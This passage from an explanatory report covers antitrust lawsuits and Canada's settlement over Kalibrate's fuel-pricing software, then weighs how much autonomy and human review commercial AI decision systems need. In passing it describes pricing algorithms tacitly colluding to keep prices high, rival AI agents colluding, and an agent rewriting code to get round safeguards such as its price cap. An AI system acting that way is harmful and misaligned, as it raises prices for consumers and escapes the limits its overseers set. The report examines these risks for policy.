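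The drivers' complaint (Economides, in *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*) uses the legal name of Kalibrate's American company. The drivers allege that the retailers gave Kalibrate confidential cost and sales data, which its software used to keep competing stations' prices high. They also allege that Kalibrate showed potential customers rivals' confidential sales volumes during product demonstrations. If the drivers can prove this, their case will be much like the one against RealPage.

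They also point to a menu option for starting or following a "restoration", a large price rise by nearly all the stations in an area. That option is weaker evidence of an agreement, because a retailer could follow a price rise just by watching rivals' signs.

The lawyers concede that retailers can override the software "in theory", but say Kalibrate advertises that customers leave up to 90% of pricing decisions to it. This doesn't show that rivals are coordinating either, because a retailer might delegate that many decisions to software that undercuts them.

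The estimates of harm are also uncertain. The drivers cite research on algorithmic petrol pricing to suggest an average overcharge of about 6 cents a gallon, and as much as 30 cents where most stations use the software. In the smallest German markets, margins rose only if every station had adopted it. In the California areas that Economides lists, the retailers named in the suit control only about 26–41% of stations. In Victorville, they control 17 of 52. Other stations there may also use Kalibrate, which keeps most of its customers' names confidential, but a 30-cent overcharge would be surprising if two-thirds of the stations were competing normally.

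Timing is also a difficulty, because the drivers want compensation for purchases since June 2022 and AB 325 took effect only in 2026. They argue that it merely clarified existing law, and its drafters included a statement saying so.

On 25 November 2026, two drivers filed a second lawsuit in the federal court in Philadelphia against Kalibrate, Wawa, QuickChek, Speedway, Kwik Trip, Murphy USA and EG America. They allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy that violates the Sherman Act and the antitrust laws of New Jersey and Ohio, according to Shore News Network's *Bombshell Lawsuit Says Wawa, Quick-Chek Used AI to Price-Fix Gasoline*. Hudson Valley Post's *New York Gas Stations Sued Over Alleged AI Price-Fixing Scheme* reports that the proposed class covers every state except California.

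These drivers estimate an average overcharge of 4 cents a gallon, rising to 19 cents where many stations use the software. FOX 29's *Wawa among gas station chains accused of using AI* points out that the drivers applied the German study's results to American prices and did not measure the retailers' own sales. The California lawyers' highest figure is a 4.5% price increase, which is 30 cents on a gallon that costs $6.67 and 19 cents on one that costs $4.22. The two lawsuits may be applying the same percentage to different pump prices, in which case their estimates don't support each other.

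The Philadelphia complaint gives the example of a Wawa and a QuickChek on opposite sides of a New Jersey highway. The drivers allege "upon information and belief" that both used Kalibrate, which means they haven't yet presented direct evidence. They also quote Murphy USA's chief executive, who told investors in 2021 that the company used "competitor data sets" with Kalibrate's system. That phrase could refer to confidential sales figures or only to public prices.

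Kalibrate's chief executive, Charles Wetzel, rejected the claims as "a fundamental misunderstanding" of fuel retailing and pricing technology. He said that, as far as he knew, no software coordinates prices between competing chains. Before either lawsuit, Kalibrate had said that it keeps its customers' data separate and lets them reject any price. Walmart said it would respond in court, and BP declined to comment, according to Transport Topics' *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices*. Neither court has decided whether the allegations are true.

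### What Canada's investigation found

Canada's Competition Bureau has examined Kalibrate more closely than the American drivers have. It began investigating in February 2024, and that July the Competition Bureau (2024) announced a court order requiring the company to hand over records. The California complaint quotes an investigator's affidavit from this inquiry, which said Kalibrate marketed its pricing services as a way to "avoid price wars".

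Three months after the California drivers sued, the Bureau ended its inquiry into the pricing software without taking action. The Blaze's *Is AI keeping your gas prices artificially high?* (2026) reports that the Bureau found no evidence that the software used one Canadian retailer's confidential information to recommend prices to another. This finding supports Kalibrate's account of how its software works, but it covers only Canada, and the lawsuits concern the software's use in the United States.

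The Bureau acted instead against a separate product, Kalibrate Market Intelligence, which covered more than 7,000 Canadian stations and showed retailers how much fuel individual competitors were selling. Kalibrate's lawyers said the few prices it contained were no use for setting fuel prices, because the company collected them once a month at most. But retailers could already see their rivals' prices on station signs, and the product gave them sales volumes, which they couldn't see for themselves.

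According to McMillan's *Kalibrating A Consent Agreement* (2026), the Bureau concluded that the product "made predicting competitors' actions easier and increased the risk of coordination". On 24 September 2026, it announced an agreement that restricts the product for ten years:

- Kalibrate can't include petrol prices or confidential data about individual retailers.
- It can report an area's total sales only if at least six stations supply that type of fuel, including three independent brands and three independent marketers.
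- Each report must cover at least a month, and customers must wait at least ten business days after the end of that period.

The minimum number of stations matters because a total can reveal individual figures. In the two-station market, each owner could subtract their own sales from the total to find the rival's. The delay makes the data less useful for punishing price cuts. In the earlier example, a rival responded to a cut within an hour, but sales figures that arrive weeks later can only help a retailer understand past behaviour.

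The Bureau relied on Canada's law against abuse of dominance, so it didn't have to show that any stations had agreed on prices or that prices had risen. It treated Kalibrate as the dominant supplier of this kind of sales data, although the product brought in only about C$2.7 million a year.

This approach avoids part of the legal gap, since an authority can act against a supplier even when it can't prove that the supplier's customers had an agreement. It would not address two stations whose separate programs had learned to collude from public prices. It is also untested. The Canadian law firm Blakes says on Mondaq that the agreement is a negotiated settlement, not a finding of liability, and that the Competition Tribunal has not ruled on the Bureau's theory. McMillan finds it unclear how the product could have involved any anticompetitive intent by Kalibrate.

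The Canadian restrictions don't apply in the United States, where Kalibrate also offers the data product, according to Kalibrate's *Compelling competitor intelligence in Canada*. If the American version shows rivals' volumes, a retailer could use them to choose its settings in the pricing software. Rivals' confidential data could then influence a station's prices even if the software never used the data directly.

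### Does human approval protect a firm?

Loeb & Loeb's *A Cautionary Tale About Algorithmic Pricing Software* (2025) advises companies not to follow the software's recommendations automatically, and to have a person make the final decision and document the review. Doing so could help a company show that it acted independently, but only if the person actually reviews the recommendations.

One Kwik Trip analyst handles prices at about 130 stores. If each store received ten new prices a day, the average across Kalibrate's sites, the analyst would have 1,300 to review daily, far too many to check properly. A log of 1,300 approvals would be weak evidence of the analyst's judgement, but a record of rejected prices, with reasons, would be more convincing.

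The design of the software can also undermine a review. The Competition Bureau published its conclusions about RealPage's and Yardi's software on 10 November 2025. According to Legal 500, guidance the Bureau issued that month lists several warning signs, including features that make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The hotel software that let managers accept recommendations with one click had this feature. That doesn't make the software illegal, and there is no evidence that it pooled rivals' data.

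If software calculates a price from a rival's confidential sales, an analyst's careful review does not fix the problem, even though the analyst may have good reasons to approve the price. A station that lets software set every price is not breaking competition law just because nobody checks the prices. The cases so far suggest that a firm should first find out where its supplier's data come from, and then decide how many prices a person needs to approve.

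### Can a firm blame its software?

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors reject this defence. They compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction, so the firm remains liable for what the algorithm does. The survey on Mondaq describes competition authorities more widely as taking the same position, even where senior managers claim to know little about how the software works. The CMA says it is screening for coordination between algorithms. It has also examined "agentic collusion", in which rival firms' AI agents interact in ways that weaken competition.

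The comparison with an employee still leaves a legal gap. A station does not break the law if its manager independently decides to match the price across the road, and by the same reasoning it does not break the law if its software independently does so. Under the Commission's rule, a firm that joins a cartel cannot blame the program, but the rule leaves open whether tacit collusion between independent programs is illegal.

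The Commission's investigations may provide a clearer answer. In March 2026, its acting competition director, named in the survey as McCallum, said it was pursuing cases on algorithmic pricing and reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale for suspicious behaviour. These cases could still turn out to involve ordinary agreements that software carried out.

An earlier Commission case shows how an illegal price can spread to firms that agreed to nothing. In 2018, the Commission fined Asus, Philips and two other electronics manufacturers €111 million for restricting the prices that online retailers could charge. Many large retailers used software that matched competitors' prices, so a manufacturer that pressed one retailer to charge more could raise prices at others too. The Commission did not fine the retailers whose software had copied the higher prices.

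Some authorities can also intervene without proving that anyone broke the law. The CMA can investigate a whole market and order firms to change how they operate if it finds that competition is not working well. It could use this power if independent pricing programs were keeping petrol prices high, but it would first need good evidence that they were.

### What AI and data protection law add

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. This requirement would address many of the weaknesses in human review, but it doesn't apply to software that prices petrol, containers or hotel rooms.

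For systems like these, the Act defines high risk through a list of uses in Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The list doesn't include pricing ordinary goods or planning routes. It does include some systems for managing workers, so a delivery firm could be covered if it used AI to evaluate its drivers' performance. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

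Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

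Article 22 doesn't cover the price on a petrol station's sign, because that price is the same for every customer and isn't a decision about any one of them. A personalised price might qualify if it were high enough to prevent someone from using an important service. Article 22 would much more clearly apply if a parcel company's software dismissed a driver for missing targets, with no person involved.

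Token human approval may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So if a bank employee rejects every applicant with a low score, the decision may still count as automated.

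## How much autonomy should a commercial decision system have?

Most arguments lead to a compromise in which a system acts alone within a fixed range and a person approves the few actions that could do serious or permanent damage. People still disagree about who should set the range, whether a human reviewer makes the system safer, and whether some kinds of autonomy are too dangerous to allow.

### Four positions on autonomy

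The case for wide autonomy within limits is that people can supervise a system well without approving everything it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes software and by default asks before each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had switched from approving actions to watching for problems. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

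Anthropic sells agents, so it gains if the law lets them operate freely. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. A pricing analyst can't test a price that way before drivers see it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person in the loop for decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people. A freight broker might let its agent send ordinary quotes and have staff approve any above $20,000. Approvals need not take much time. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). If a broker's agent took 10,000 actions a day and the same share were irreversible, staff would have 80 irreversible actions to approve. The share could be higher in freight,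 though, because about half of the sampled actions were in software engineering.

A value threshold applies to one action at a time, so it can miss losses that build up over many small actions. On Anthropic's ten-point scale, automated cryptocurrency trading had an average risk of 2.2. That score may be right for a single small trade, but few of Knight Capital's four million faulty trades would have looked large on their own.

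Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certification in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and evidence that it never acts more independently than a stated level. That body would run its own tests and issue a certificate that caps the agent's autonomy. If the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though minor updates could follow a faster procedure.

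Certification would mean that someone other than the firm checks the system before it affects customers. But these certificates would cover how independently a system acts, so two Q-learning programs could both have valid ones while keeping petrol prices high. To certify market decisions, an authority would need to add a test like the forced price cut in the collusion experiments, and the result might not hold against a different rival. Pricing software that retrains every night would also need a new certificate each time, unless the authority defined which changes require one.

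Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent narrowly, as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. Developers who control which code an agent can run can block dangerous actions, for example by cutting off its communication with outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code may get round a safeguard in a way nobody foresaw. Mitchell and her colleagues see many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, so they favour systems that leave people some control.

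Their refusal to accept full autonomy would affect few of today's pricing or trading systems. An unattended repricer isn't fully autonomous in this sense, and neither was Knight's router. A language-model agent would be fully autonomous if it could rewrite the program that enforces its price cap, so a firm should keep the cap in separate software that the agent can't change.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people found the mistake by comparing warning systems. Those people had independent information and time to use it, and an analyst who sees only the software's own estimate has neither.

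### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that human review can give false assurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Requiring review can make a faulty algorithm easier to adopt, because officials can point to the person who checks it. The reviewer may also take the blame for failures instead of the people who chose or sold the software. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, institutions should justify using it at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works.

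Green's evidence comes from government, and a firm that loses money through poor review has more reason to notice the problem. His argument is stronger when customers, rather than the firm, bear the loss. A long log of approved petrol prices might reassure a regulator even if the analyst had read almost none of them. Green has since made a similar point about companies' online platforms. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that reviewers there are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases.

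The replies mostly accept that review often fails but disagree about the remedy. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Citigroup's trader had the power to stop his order but overlooked the figures that showed it was wrong. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't find the fault. On this view, each firm should have supplied what its staff lacked, such as a clearer screen or a working stop button.

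*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer of a larger system for managing risk, because oversight can't deal with every risk. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects a reviewer to catch everything, but it doesn't address Green's worry that having a reviewer will lead a firm to neglect the other layers.

Warning reviewers about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, may not be enough either. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of this bias. But the students in the flight-simulation experiment often followed their automatic aid's bad instructions even though they knew it could be wrong.

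### What the economics of delegation adds

Economists studied when to delegate decisions long before firms used AI. In a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, an owner decides whether to let an employee choose a project. The employee may know more than the owner but want something different. If the owner delegates the choice, the owner loses some control, but the employee has more reason to learn about the options. The owner should therefore delegate when the benefit of the employee's better information outweighs the harm from their different goals.

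Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to people working with AI. In their version, the software shares the owner's goal but finds the best action only some of the time. The manager has different preferences and must make an effort to learn about the options.

Suppose the best action earns the firm €100, the manager's favourite earns it €80, and the software finds the best action half the time. If the manager has the final say and learns enough to choose 75% of the time, following the software otherwise, the firm earns an average of

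0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 100 = €72.50.

If the software has the final say, the manager's knowledge matters only when the software finds nothing. The manager makes less effort, learns enough only 50% of the time, and the firm earns

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = €70.

The model gives these effort levels if the manager values the firm's best action half as much as their own favourite and extra effort becomes steadily more burdensome. If the manager had kept up the same effort, giving the software the final say would have earned €80. Athey and colleagues call this drop in effort falling "asleep at the wheel". With these numbers, the software should have the final say only if it finds the best action more than two-thirds of the time.

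Oddly, the model implies that a firm may gain from less reliable software because it keeps the manager alert. This is a theoretical result from a working paper, and a firm that chose worse software on purpose would find that hard to defend after an accident. A more practical response is to change how reviewers are paid, for example by rewarding them for the errors they catch. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

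### Why a limited range often works best

Software can have the wrong goal too. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study an owner who limits which actions a better-informed but biased agent may choose. If their goals are close enough, the owner does best to set a range and let the agent choose freely within it.

Suppose the best margin for a petrol station varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12 cents. Only the software can calculate it. The software maximises today's profit and ignores the later business that each sale brings, so it always sets the margin 1 cent higher than the owner would want. In the two-station market, if the rival's price stays the same, a margin d cents away from the best one costs the owner €4 × d² a day.

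| What the owner allows | Average cost of wrong margins |
|---|---|
| Only 10 cents | €5.33 a day |
| Any margin | €4.00 a day |
| Any margin up to 11 cents | €2.67 a day |

Full freedom beats a fixed margin here because the software's information adds more than the difference in goals takes away. The cap does better than either. On days when the best margin is below 10 cents, the software still charges a cent too much. On the other days, the cap holds the margin at 11 cents, the average of the best margins on those days.

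Even a perfect reviewer could save the owner only the remaining €2.67. If the station changed its price 21 times a day and each check cost €0.25, reviewing every price would cost €5.25 a day.

The best range narrows as the software's goals move away from the owner's. If the software always wanted 2 cents too much, the best cap would be 10 cents. The software would hit that cap every day, so the owner might as well fix the margin. For repeated decisions, Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational Delegation* finds that letting the agent decide up to a threshold is nearly always best when the difference in goals is small.

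An owner who knew that the software's prices were exactly a cent too high could correct its goal, which is much harder to do with an employee. But owners rarely know the size of the error, and a cap also catches mistakes unrelated to the goal, such as a misplaced decimal point.

### When is a check worth its cost?

A person should check a decision when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of checking and delay.

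Suppose 0.5% of a fuel chain's prices are wrong, an analyst catches half of the errors, and each error costs €20. Checking a price then saves an average of 0.005 × 0.5 × 20 = €0.05. If the analyst costs €30 an hour and a check takes half a minute, each check costs €0.25, so the chain loses an average of €0.20 per check. With the other figures unchanged, a check would pay only if a mistake cost more than €100, so the chain could use that as its threshold for requiring approval.

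For an unusual freight contract, the error rate might be 5% and the loss per error €2,000. A check that catches half the errors is then worth €50, or 100 minutes of the same analyst's time. The broker would still have to subtract the cost of losing any customers who went elsewhere while waiting.

This calculation assumes that the analyst never spoils a good decision. If the analyst ruins one good petrol price in 200, and each mistake costs €20, the average loss is about €0.10 per check, twice what the review gains. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper, finds that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. That can be sensible if the input costs more than it adds.

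### Where the calculation fails

The rule treats errors as separate, but software often repeats one error everywhere. Suppose a software update has a 0.5% chance of introducing a mistake that costs €20 at each of 3,000 stations. The possible loss is €60,000 and the expected loss is €300, so a test that would catch the mistake half the time is worth €150. That justifies several hours of testing the update, even though checking any one price isn't worth half a minute.

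It also counts only the firm's own losses. If software raises both margins in the two-station market from 10 to 15 cents, each station earns €50 a day more, while its remaining customers pay €150 a day more. The owner has no financial reason to look for this "error" and some reason not to. A regulator would have to include the drivers' losses in the calculation, or impose a limit or test that the firm wouldn't choose.

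Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a firm can't survive. A one-in-a-million chance of losing €100 million has the same expected loss as the freight contract, €50, if half of such errors are caught. A broker can make up for a bad contract with the next hundred good ones, but one €100 million loss would bankrupt a firm with €60 million before later gains could offset it.

A firm also can't measure such a small risk from its own records. Even after 100,000 decisions without a disaster, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the same check would be worth €1,500 instead of €50. A hard limit on the possible loss is safer here because it doesn't depend on knowing the error rate.

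### A petrol price, a trade and a voyage plan

| | Petrol price | High-speed trade | Voyage plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes | Microseconds | Hours or days |
| Can the firm reverse it? | Usually, for later customers | Only by trading again, perhaps at a worse price | The route, yes; burnt fuel or a shipwreck, no |
| Loss from one mistake | Usually tens of euros at most | Usually small | Thousands of dollars in fuel, or the ship and its crew |
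| Shared errors | One fault can affect a whole chain | One fault can send millions of orders | A bad forecast or fuel model can affect a fleet |
| Harm to others | Drivers pay more | Other investors lose money | Danger to the crew, other ships and the sea |

For petrol, these criteria favour letting the software set ordinary prices within a range, with a person approving large changes and new versions of the software. The law can change that answer by making a price harder to reverse. In Germany, for example, a station can't raise its noon price until the next day. In the two-station market, a margin 2 cents too low costs €16 if it lasts all day but only about €0.76 if the station changes its price 21 times a day. If 5% of prices have this error and an analyst catches half of the errors, a check is worth €0.40 for the German noon price and €0.02 for an ordinary price change. If each check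 costs €0.25, only the noon price is worth reviewing.

High-speed trades happen too fast for people to approve each one, so they have to approve the strategy, each change to the program and the limits on its total position. Those limits matter more in trading than in fuel retail because a small fault can use up a firm's capital within an hour.

A voyage plan is the best candidate for human approval. If one plan in 20 wastes $40,000 of fuel and the master catches half of those, a review saves $1,000 on average, far more than the cost of the hour it might take. Review would be justified even if it never saved any fuel, because a bad plan could kill people.

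A ship's master can approve a voyage plan without approving every turn of the rudder. Anthropic took a similar approach in Claude Code because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests. In Plan Mode, the agent presents its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it acts, and the user can still intervene later. A fuel chain could similarly have a manager approve each day's price range and let the software set individual prices within it.

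### What remains in dispute

All of these positions are compatible with combining limits and some human approval, but they differ over who should decide. Anthropic thinks it is too early for the law to prescribe particular forms of oversight, and wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. That leaves many of the choices to firms, which have little reason to consider harm to anyone else. Certification would give part of the decision to an outsider, but it would cause delay, and the outsider's tests might not resemble the market.

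A good safety record wouldn't settle the dispute over full autonomy, because Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control however capable the system becomes. Feng and colleagues accept that full autonomy might be justified if human involvement made the results worse, or if the agent worked in a closed environment such as a simulation. A pricing or trading system in a real market wouldn't meet the second condition. As for the first, evidence that people make the system's average results worse wouldn't account for rare disasters that someone might have stopped.

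Writers also disagree about what to do when a reviewer adds nothing. Green would require the institution to show that its oversight works or give up the algorithm. *The red flag for AI?*, a commentary on a personal website, proposes replacing many checks before a decision with clear ways to contest the decision and correct it quickly afterwards. A retailer that overcharges a known customer can refund the money the next day. But a petrol station may never find out who paid in cash, and a shipping company can't undo a collision.
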